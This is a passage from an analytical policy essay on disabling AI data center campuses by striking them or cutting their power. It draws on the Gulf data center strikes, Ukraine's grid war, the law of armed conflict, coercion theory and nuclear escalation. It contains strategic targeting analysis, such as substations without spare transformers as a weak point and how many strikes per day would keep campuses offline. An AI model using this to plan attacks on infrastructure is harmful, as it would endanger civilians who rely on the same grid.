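A direct strike's main advantage for the attacker is that backup power doesn't protect against it. A campus may have two days of diesel, a gas plant and a spare transformer, but none of these can run a burned server hall. An attacker may also need fewer direct strikes. AWS still had no working region in Bahrain on September 15, 167 days after the strike of April 1. In the outage model, an attacker would need about 28 successful strikes on its power supply to keep a campus without backup off the grid for half that time, assuming each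 repair takes three days.

An attacker who strikes a large data center directly has to damage enough of it to shut it down. A few drones were enough to disable cloud data centers in the Gulf for months, but a gigawatt campus may have many separate buildings, each with its own power and cooling equipment. All of these buildings may depend on one substation. If it has no spare transformers, cutting the power there could stop the whole campus with much less destruction, and for longer than the Gulf sites have been offline so far.

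A warning helps the owner more before a power cut than before a strike on the buildings. Gizmodo's *Amazon Facilities in Bahrain Hit Again as Iran Follows Through on Threat* reported that Iran threatened US technology companies a day before the April strike. Amazon was not on the initial list, so the warning was of limited use to it. One day is enough to evacuate a building and copy some data, but not to move many servers. Before a power cut, the staff could use that day to save a training run and fill the fuel tanks. If the threat lasted for months, the owner would have time to buy transformers, which would make the attack much less effective.

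Cutting the power could harm other people more or less than striking the data center, depending on where the attacker cuts it. Damage to a substation that serves only the campus may leave the neighbors with power, although suddenly losing a gigawatt of demand can disturb the voltage on the wider grid, as the Virginia events showed. Damage to the grid around the campus could black out a city, whereas a strike on a remote training campus would mostly endanger its staff. For this reason, Delaney suggests that governments that favor MAIM should build data centers far from critical infrastructure.

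### What the owner can do with chips that have no power

An outage normally leaves the chips intact, so the owner can restart them after the repair or bring in mobile generators. If the repair will take a year, the owner has more reason to move the chips to another campus. If a server rack and its share of the cooling draw 140 kilowatts, a 1-gigawatt campus has about 7,000 racks, which would fill about 350 trucks at 20 racks per truck.

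Trucking the chips out would be easier than finding another site to run them. The site would need suitable cooling and networking and a gigawatt of spare power, which few will have, since developers already wait years for grid connections in some places. The owner would more likely take older chips out of service at other data centers and use their electricity to run the newer ones. This would recover only part of the lost computing capacity, but the owner would still be better off than if a strike had destroyed the chips.

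For the same reason, the Gulf customers' quick recovery is a poor guide to how an AI company would recover from a direct strike. Each of those customers probably needed only a small part of a region's capacity, and AWS had other regions. An AI company that lost a large campus would have to replace hundreds of thousands of chips.

### How long destroying chips would delay a country

Even destroying most of a country's AI chips might not delay its AI development for long. A 2026 model of such attacks on the United States and China starts with the "effective compute" needed to train the AI system the attacker wants to prevent. Effective compute combines the hardware with the efficiency of the algorithms, so a new algorithm that needs half as much computing for the same result doubles the effective compute of every chip.

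The model then projects each country's future computing power from a forecast of global growth and Epoch AI's data on existing clusters. It also estimates how more computing power speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. A simulated attack removes some of the hardware, and the delay is the extra time the country needs to reach the target. The scenarios vary how much the attacker destroys, whether it also hits chip factories, whether it keeps striking, and whether the government gives the surviving chips to the leading company.

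A single attack that destroys 50–90% of existing computing power causes very little delay, because so much new hardware arrives every year. As a simplified example, suppose a country's stock of chips doubles every year, and an attack destroys a share s of today's stock but doesn't affect planned deliveries. After t years the country has 2^t − s times today's stock instead of 2^t, so it reaches L times today's stock log₂(1 + s/L) years later than it otherwise would.

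If the attack destroys 90% of the chips, the country needs about 11 months to rebuild its stock (s = 0.9, L = 1). But if the dangerous system needs four times today's stock (L = 4), the same attack delays it by only about three and a half months, and destroying 50% of the chips would delay it by two months. This calculation leaves out algorithms, which the full model includes.

Attacks on chip factories cause a peak delay almost ten times as long in the model. They work best before most of the necessary chips exist, which is also when governments have the least evidence that an attack is needed. Hitting factories and data centers together makes the effect last longer without increasing the peak delay much. The longest delays come from persistent strikes, in which the attacker first destroys 90% of the chips and then 90% of the new ones every month. Even so, no scenario delays superintelligence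 by more than about three years if the attack comes in the last year of its development.

The defender can shorten these delays by concentrating its surviving computing power. In the model, the government can give 90% of it to the leading company, which then uses it only for AI research. This nearly cancels the delay from the combined attack on factories and data centers. After a weaker attack, the leading company could end up with more computing power than if there had been no attack.

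### What follows for power cuts

The strike scenarios remove hardware permanently and don't cover intact chips without power. A temporary power cut should usually cause less delay than destroying the same share of chips, because the chips can run again when power returns.

The doubling example gives a rough idea of the difference. Over two years, the country would normally do about 4.3 times as much computing as today's chips do in one year. Destroying 90% of today's chips would remove 1.8 of that 4.3, or 42%. Cutting power to the same chips for six months would remove 0.45, or about 10%. A power cut would have to last the full two years to remove as much computing as destruction, assuming the owners moved none of the chips.

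The number of campuses makes this harder for the attacker. Under the model, an attacker would have to hit several dozen targets to cause a long delay. If repairs again take three days, keeping 30 campuses with no backup power off the grid half the time would take five successful strikes a day. That is close to the roughly six attacks a day Russia carried out on all of Ukraine's energy facilities in September and October 2026, not all of which disabled their targets. If the campuses had backup power, the attacker would need even more strikes.

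A persistent campaign against power also ends differently from one against chips. If new chips keep arriving while campuses have no electricity, the chips accumulate undamaged. When power returns, the country has almost the same hardware it would have had without the attack, and has lost only the research it could have done in the meantime. The attacker can therefore offer to end the campaign as part of a negotiation, but has reason to fear that the country will then put all of that hardware to use.

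An attack could still achieve a lot if one company were far ahead and trained its models at one or two campuses with no spare transformers. The country's total computing power would then matter less than how long that company needed to find chips elsewhere. The government could help by taking chips from other companies, so even then the delay might be much shorter than the repair time.

### How far to trust these estimates

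The forecasts depend most on continued growth in computing power. If the stock of chips grew by 50% a year instead of doubling, destroying 90% of it would set the country back by 19 months instead of 11. The model also assumes that the defender keeps building through the attacks. In the model, strikes would scare off private investors, but a government might replace their money.

Evidence from the Gulf is mixed. Before the war, Emirati and US officials said that OpenAI would be the first tenant of a planned 5-gigawatt complex in the Emirates. By September 2026 the company had not signed a lease and the deal appeared to have stalled, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times as *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Amazon, however, is replacing its damaged equipment and planned to invest $220 billion worldwide in 2026, as Haranas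 reports. Companies afraid to build in the Gulf can build in the United States. If US campuses were attacked, companies would have fewer alternatives, and the delays could be longer than the model predicts.

A long shortage of electricity could also slow the growth itself. New campuses need transformers and grid connections too, so if strikes used up the country's spare transformers, new chips might sit unused for longer than in a simple six-month outage. The effect could then resemble that of hitting the chip factories. But an attacker would need to damage far more of the grid than a few campuses' connections, and the defender would probably give the AI projects priority for the remaining equipment.

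Any attack on hardware achieves less the faster AI improves its own algorithms. The three-year limit assumes that AI systems increasingly speed up AI research, which lets a country make up for missing chips with better software. If that assumption is wrong, destroying data centers and cutting their power for long periods would both cause longer delays.

Owners may also protect their buildings. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported that the Emirates were considering underground data centers. These would be harder to destroy, but they would still need power and cooling, and much of that equipment would probably remain above ground. If such sites become common, cutting the power could be the easier way to stop them, although the chips would survive.

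## Civilian harm, law and coercion

An attack on an AI campus's power supply could spare the chips and staff but still hurt outsiders who depend on the same equipment. In Ukraine, power cuts disrupted heating, water, hospitals and transport within hours. Whether an attack on a campus's power supply could be lawful depends in large part on how far the harm spreads.

### How power cuts reached homes and hospitals

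Nearly 95% of Kyiv's three million residents depend on district heating, which electric pumps deliver to high-rise buildings, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Attacks on Ukraine's Energy Infrastructure* (2024). Pumps also lift drinking water to the upper floors. When the power fails, residents can lose light, heat and water together. Elevators also stop, which has trapped many older and disabled people in their apartments. Most of Ukraine's sewage systems are not prepared for a blackout longer than three days.

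After the attack of March 22, 2024, outages in Kharkiv and Odesa disrupted water, heating, public transport and telecommunications for two to three days. Kharkiv's air raid alarms also lost power, so emergency workers went around the city warning people in person.

Ukrainian hospitals must have backup generators, but these usually can't run the elevators, and some facilities in one southern region burned 700 liters of fuel a day. When a strike on a thermal plant in Dnipro cut the power for three days, a district hospital had to move its patients elsewhere. Physicians for Human Rights and the Ukrainian group Truth Hounds surveyed health workers about the effects on health care and received 20 reports of deaths and 36 of permanent harm. Several workers may have reported the same death, and a survey can't establish that a patient would have lived if the power had stayed on. UN monitors found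 that the strikes themselves killed at least 18 civilians near electricity facilities from March to August 2024. Nobody knows the full indirect toll, and the monitors expect long-term effects to exceed the harm suffered by then.

The winter of 2025–2026 was worse. From October to March, Russia carried out at least 423 attacks on electricity facilities and 74 on heating plants and related equipment, according to the UN Human Rights Office's *UN report details increase in civilian deaths amid systematic strikes* (2026). At times people had electricity for only a couple of hours a day. Hundreds of thousands lost their heating, many for weeks, while temperatures fell below −20°C, according to the United Nations in Ukraine's *Attacks against Ukraine’s energy infrastructure and update on the human rights situation* (2026).

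Kyiv's mayor estimated from mobile phone data that 600,000 of the city's 3.6 million residents had left by late January, though the city's military administration thought this was too high. Most schools stayed closed until February, partly to save energy for homes. *Thousands of locals have left Kyiv amid blackouts* (Kunytskyi and Sawyzkyj, 2026) also cites a mother who said her child's kindergarten was open but only 11 to 13°C inside.

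Some homes stayed cold after the power returned, because water had frozen in their pipes and burst them. The Ukrainian business site Liga reported in *It can be as low as 1C in the apartments* that half of Kyiv's buildings lost heating after the attack of January 9, 2026. T4P's *On the Brink of Utility Disaster* (2026) describes a building where workers restored the heat after two days and a pipe burst on the top floor. Roman Nitsovych, research director of DiXi Group, told Kunytskyi and Sawyzkyj that buildings with burst pipes would probably have no heating until spring.

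Most buildings got their heat back much sooner. The Kyiv Independent's *100 homes still remain without heating in Kyiv after Russian attacks* (2026) reports that 2,600 high-rises lost heating after the attack of February 12, and that crews had restored it to 2,500 of them four days later. But a short outage in severe cold can leave a minority of households without heat for months, so an attacker planning a three-day winter blackout of a city can't assume the harm will also last three days.

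### Reduced output at nuclear plants

Nuclear plants need the grid to carry their electricity and to power their cooling and safety systems, and damage to a substation can interfere with both. The IAEA's *Update 334* reports that the Khmelnytskyi and Rivne plants reduced their output after attacks affected several substations critical to nuclear safety. In another statement, the IAEA said all three operating plants had lowered their power for the second time in less than two weeks, as a precaution during widespread attacks.

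These reductions can be short. Some reactors ran at lower power for several hours after the attack of December 25, 2024, according to the IAEA's *Update 268* (2025). But reductions can last as long as the repairs. Ukraine's energy ministry said that nuclear output remained partly reduced while crews worked on the substations that carry it to the grid, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

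The IAEA's *Update 339* describes a wider power failure, apparently the one of January 31, 2026. One reactor shut down automatically, and the closed Chornobyl plant lost all outside power. The IAEA linked the failure to military activity. That can be right even if the failure spread because of earlier damage rather than an attack that night.

Nuclear plants have diesel generators in case they lose outside power, so losing it doesn't by itself cause an accident, but it does remove a layer of protection. If a substation that feeds an AI campus also serves a nuclear plant, an attack on it could cut far more electricity than the campus uses and create a nuclear safety problem.

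### When an electricity facility is a lawful target

The laws of war allow attacks only on military objectives. Under the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying or disabling it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

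A substation that feeds an arms factory may meet this test, but it doesn't qualify merely because soldiers use some power from the same grid. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine says an attacker must assess each facility separately, and that the benefit of weakening the overall grid may be too "remote, hypothetical or indeterminate" to count as a definite advantage. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, and its military also treats objects that sustain a country's war effort as military objectives, which could include many more power plants.

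Even if a facility is a military objective, the attack must be proportionate, meaning that the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. This depends on what a commander could foresee before the strike. The UN monitors argue that the expected harm includes foreseeable knock-on effects, such as a loss of water or heating, though states disagree about how far along the chain of effects a commander has to look. After four winters of published evidence from Ukraine, an attacker could hardly claim to be surprised by these effects.

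The attacker must also take all feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm. If two targets offer a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one that is expected to endanger fewer civilians. The monitors concluded that Russia failed to take adequate precautions in 2024 because it kept striking damaged sites even though the effects on civilians were publicly known.

Two further rules restrict attacks that cause blackouts. The first bans destroying objects that civilians need for survival if the purpose is to deprive civilians of them, and it may protect a plant that heats a city in winter. The second bans attacks whose main purpose is to terrorize civilians.

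### The warrants, the UN finding and Russia's answer

In March 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants over strikes on power plants and substations for Sergei Kobylash, who commanded Russia's long-range aviation, and Viktor Sokolov, who commanded its Black Sea Fleet (Khan, *Statement by Prosecutor Karim A.A. Khan KC*, 2024). In June the court added warrants for Sergei Shoigu, who was defense minister during the strikes, and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff (International Criminal Court, *Situation in Ukraine*, 2024).

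All four are accused of the same crimes from October 10, 2022, to at least March 9, 2023: the war crimes of directing attacks at civilian objects and causing excessive incidental harm, and the crime against humanity of inhumane acts. The first war crime covers attacks on civilian substations, while the second covers attacks on those that had become military objectives, because the expected harm to civilians was still "clearly excessive". The judges therefore didn't have to classify every installation before issuing the warrants.

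These warrants matter for AI campuses because Russia mostly struck the transmission grid that winter, so a strike on a substation can lead to criminal charges even if it kills nobody at the site. But a warrant requires only reasonable grounds to believe that a person committed a crime, which is much less than a conviction requires. The court also keeps the warrants' contents secret to protect witnesses, so outsiders can't see how the judges weighed the harm from any particular strike.

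The Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, a group of experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council, reached its conclusions more gradually. In March 2023 its chair, Erik Møse, said that the attacks on energy "may amount to crimes against humanity" and called for further investigation, according to UN News' *Russia’s energy grid attacks, torture in Ukraine, could be crimes against humanity*. The commission had also found the war crime of causing excessive harm to civilians. In October 2026 it concluded that Russian authorities had committed crimes against humanity and intentionally attacked civilian objects.

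The 2026 finding relies on accounts from 255 people who lived through the previous winter and on evidence from officials, doctors and other organizations. According to the United Nations in Ukraine, the commission found that Russian commanders knew how badly people in large cities needed the heating plants, and that Russia had a state policy to deprive civilians of electricity and make them suffer. The commission can investigate but can't convict anyone.

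Russia says it strikes only military or military-related targets, or targets used in the interest of Ukraine's armed forces. Its UN mission said it does not recognize the commission's mandate and that the findings rest on "falsified data", according to ABC News' *Russia committed war crimes in Ukraine by attacking energy grid* (2026).

deHahn (2026), in *Russia 'committed war crimes' on civilians in Ukraine, UN inquiry says*, quotes the commission's answer. It cites the wide geographic spread of the attacks, their known effects on the population over time, and the civilian use of some of the facilities, and concludes that the targets included civilian objects. Civilian use alone would not settle the matter, since nearly every electricity facility has some. The pattern of attacks is better evidence, because an attacker who wants to cut power to arms factories has little reason to keep striking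 heating plants across the country.

The strike on Kyiv's Darnytska plant on February 3, 2026 left more than 1,100 apartment buildings without heat, and the mayor expected repairs to take at least two months. According to Euromaidan Press' *Kyiv residents face months without heat after Russian strike*, the plant's only function was to heat civilian homes. But it is a combined heat and power plant, so Russia could argue that it also supplied electricity for military use. Russia would still have to show that the military advantage justified leaving that many buildings without heat in February.

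The commission also looked at Ukraine's attacks on energy infrastructure in Russia and occupied territory but could not assess their effects, because Russia gave it no access. Although Russia started the war, the same rules apply to those attacks, including the ones that cut power and heat in Russia's Belgorod region.

### Would force against an AI project be lawful at all?

A state considering an attack on an AI campus in peacetime must establish whether it may legally use force at all before it considers which transformer it may hit. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other. The main exceptions are force authorized by the Security Council and self-defense against an armed attack.

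Training a powerful AI model is not an armed attack. Some governments claim a right to strike first when an attack is imminent, but a project that might give a rival an overwhelming lead in a year or two would not usually count as an imminent attack. Supporters of MAIM could reply that waiting would be suicidal. That is a serious strategic argument, but accepting it as law would let states attack each other over almost any promising military technology.

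The closest precedent is probably Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor. Israel said it had acted in self-defense against a future nuclear threat. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a violation of the UN Charter. An AI project would be harder to judge than a reactor, because outsiders know less about what it can do and when it will become dangerous.

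The Security Council is unlikely to authorize force in the cases that matter most, because the United States, China and Russia can each veto a resolution against their own projects. If a state broke an AI agreement, the others could suspend their own obligations or impose sanctions, but the breach alone would not entitle them to use force. If the host government agrees to disconnect the data center campus, other states don't need a legal basis for force.

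The Charter also forbids threats of unlawful force, so MAIM has a legal problem even if nobody ever attacks. The problem is clearest for threats of missile strikes. States disagree about when a cyberattack counts as force. One that caused a brief outage without damaging anything might not count, though it could still violate the other state's sovereignty.

The rules on starting a war are separate from the rules on fighting it. Hitting only military objectives does not make an aggressor's war lawful, and a state that is lawfully defending itself still may not cause excessive harm to civilians.

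### A shared grid, a dedicated line and an on-site plant

Suppose two states are already at war and a 1-gigawatt data center campus is developing AI for one side's armed forces. The other side might consider attacking several parts of the campus's power supply.

| Equipment | Other people affected | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Substation shared with a city | Everyone who depends on it | Whether the harm to civilians would be excessive |
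| Transformers and line used only by the campus | Few, unless the sudden loss of demand disturbs the grid | Whether the campus is a military objective |
| On-site gas plant | Its workers, and neighbors if it also supplies them | Whether the campus is a military objective, and the danger to workers |
| Neighboring nuclear plant | Possibly a whole region | Special protection against releasing radiation |

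If the shared substation also supplies 200 megawatts to other users, they draw as much power as about 170,000 American homes use on average. Losing power for three hours in spring would be a nuisance for most households, but losing it for three weeks in January could bring the kind of harm seen in Kyiv. The length of the outage depends partly on spare transformers that the attacker may know nothing about. A longer outage on shared equipment delays the AI project more, but it also harms civilians more and is harder to justify.

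The dilemma mostly disappears if the equipment serves only the campus, because attacking it would cause little civilian harm to weigh against the military advantage. It would also be easier to argue that the equipment contributes to military action, since all its power goes to the campus. If attacking the dedicated line or the shared substation would have the same effect on the campus, the duty to take precautions favors attacking the line, because it serves no one else.

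However, the campus may itself serve civilians. If its chips also run services for hospitals and banks, cutting a dedicated power line could harm people far away, as the strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf did. A remote training campus without outside customers is the easiest case. Civilians who work at an on-site power plant also count in the assessment. Of the 18 people killed near Ukrainian electricity facilities from March to August 2024, two worked at those facilities.

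Attacks on nuclear plants are the hardest to justify legally. The First Additional Protocol generally prohibits attacking a nuclear power plant, even one that is a military objective, if the attack could release dangerous radiation and cause severe civilian losses. It makes an exception only when the plant gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. Powering a training run for a model that the army might use later would probably not count as direct support.

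It remains unclear when a commercial AI campus becomes a military objective. The case for treating it as one is fairly strong if the armed forces already use it for operations. The legal definition also covers an object's "purpose", meaning its intended future use, but the attacker needs evidence of that intention. The case is weaker if it rests on a general-purpose model that could help an army, a drug company or a school, and weaker still if it rests on the fear that the model might become superintelligent.

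The legal case for a strike also depends on its likely effect. If a well-prepared campus would lose only a day of computing, the attacker would struggle in most wars to argue that the strike offered a definite military advantage.

### Did the campaign coerce Ukraine?

*Airstrikes and Atrocities* (2025), by Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, argues that Russia attacks civilians and infrastructure to make Ukrainians press their government to surrender, or else to kill or disperse them. By December 2026 Ukraine had not yielded. A few Kyiv residents told the German broadcaster DW during the winter that surrender was not an option and that it was "better to hold out". These interviews don't measure public opinion, but the government's decision to keep fighting through four winters of attacks also suggests that Ukrainians were unwilling to surrender.

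This fits the argument of the US political scientist Robert Pape in *Bombing to Win* (1996), which compares punishment, which makes war worse for civilians, with denial, which makes the enemy's military strategy fail. Pape found that punishment rarely makes governments give in. Modern states can withstand a great deal of civilian suffering, and bombing tends to make people angrier at the attacker than at their own leaders. Denial works better because a government has little reason to continue with a plan that can no longer succeed.

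Ukraine is a hard test of whether punishing civilians can coerce a government, because Russia was demanding so much. The Harvard clinic quotes the Kremlin's stated goal of returning Ukraine to its "natural state as part of the Russian world". People who expect to lose their country if they give in may endure weeks of cold instead. A demand to pause one AI project would be much smaller, and a government might accept it to keep the power on. But if that government believes pausing would let its rival build superintelligence first, it may see the demand as almost as dangerous as Ukraine sees Russia's.

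Serbia is the best case for the view that attacking a power grid can coerce a government. NATO attacked Serbia's power grid in the spring of 1999, and in June President Slobodan Milošević agreed to withdraw from Kosovo. Scholars still dispute how much the blackouts contributed, because Milošević was also losing Russian support and faced a possible ground invasion.

Some also argue that a campaign can succeed without forcing a surrender, because the damage gradually weakens the state. The 2024 figures from the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine partly support this. Power companies had lost an estimated $18 billion by May 2024. In July, 49% of the people interviewed while leaving Ukraine gave the energy situation as a reason. The National Bank forecast that another 500,000 people would leave in 2024 and 2025. Fewer workers and less tax revenue make it harder to fight a long war,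 and air defenses that guard power plants can't protect troops at the front.

Pape's argument doesn't rule out that attacks on the grid could work through denial. If power cuts eventually left Ukraine unable to produce weapons or supply its army, they would work whatever civilians thought. By December 2026 the campaign had clearly made the war more expensive for Ukraine but had not decided its outcome. It's unclear whether Russia would have gained more by using the same thousands of missiles and drones at the front.

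### Stopping a project or persuading a government

The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished brute force from coercion, which works through the other side's decisions. An attacker who uses brute force to stop an AI project needs the computers to stay off, and the host government's views matter only if they affect repairs or retaliation. An attacker who uses coercion needs the government to believe that the attacks will continue if it refuses to stop the project and end if it complies.

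A power cut can therefore succeed at disabling a data center but fail at coercing a government, or the reverse. A three-day outage barely delays a training run, but it might convince a government that worse will follow. A two-year outage could stop one campus but also convince the government to spend whatever it takes to build others.

Coercion also requires a way to verify compliance. If the government agrees to stop training but the attacker can't tell whether the work has moved to another site, the attacks may continue and the government has no reason to comply. Meters at a known campus would help only if inspectors could also rule out secret sites.

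An attack on a campus's own power supply is closer to denial than to punishment, because it tries to make the project fail. Pape's doubts about bombing civilians therefore don't directly apply to it. But if spares and on-site generation keep the campus running and the attacker responds by blacking out nearby cities, the strategy becomes punishment, which has a poor record and the weakest legal case.

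### How a nuclear-armed state might read the strikes

The attacker may see a strike on a substation as a limited way to delay an AI project, but the country under attack has to judge it within minutes, with much less information. Its radar operators can't tell whether an incoming missile carries a nuclear warhead, and may not know whether it will hit a transformer or a command center. The grid also supplies military bases, radars and communications. These have backup power, but a spreading blackout could still look like preparation for a larger attack.

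Official nuclear policies give some reason for caution. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review listed attacks on civilian infrastructure among the non-nuclear attacks that could lead the United States to consider using nuclear weapons. Russia's doctrine, revised in 2024, allows a nuclear response to attacks on critical state or military facilities if their loss would disrupt the country's nuclear forces. Governments keep such statements vague to deter as many attacks as possible, so the statements don't show how a president would respond to a damaged substation.

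Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons when Ukraine struck its grid. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to mistake the strikes for the start of a nuclear attack. The United States and China both have them, so either could mistake the other's strikes for the start of one.

The risk probably depends most on how much of the grid fails and how often the attacker strikes. Damage to one campus's transformers is easier to recognize as limited than a regional blackout that forces nuclear plants to reduce power. If repairs take only days, however, the attacker has to strike repeatedly, and each new salvo could be mistaken for the start of a larger attack. The attacker could announce the target and purpose in advance to prevent this, but the warning would also help the owner and give the military time to prepare its defenses.
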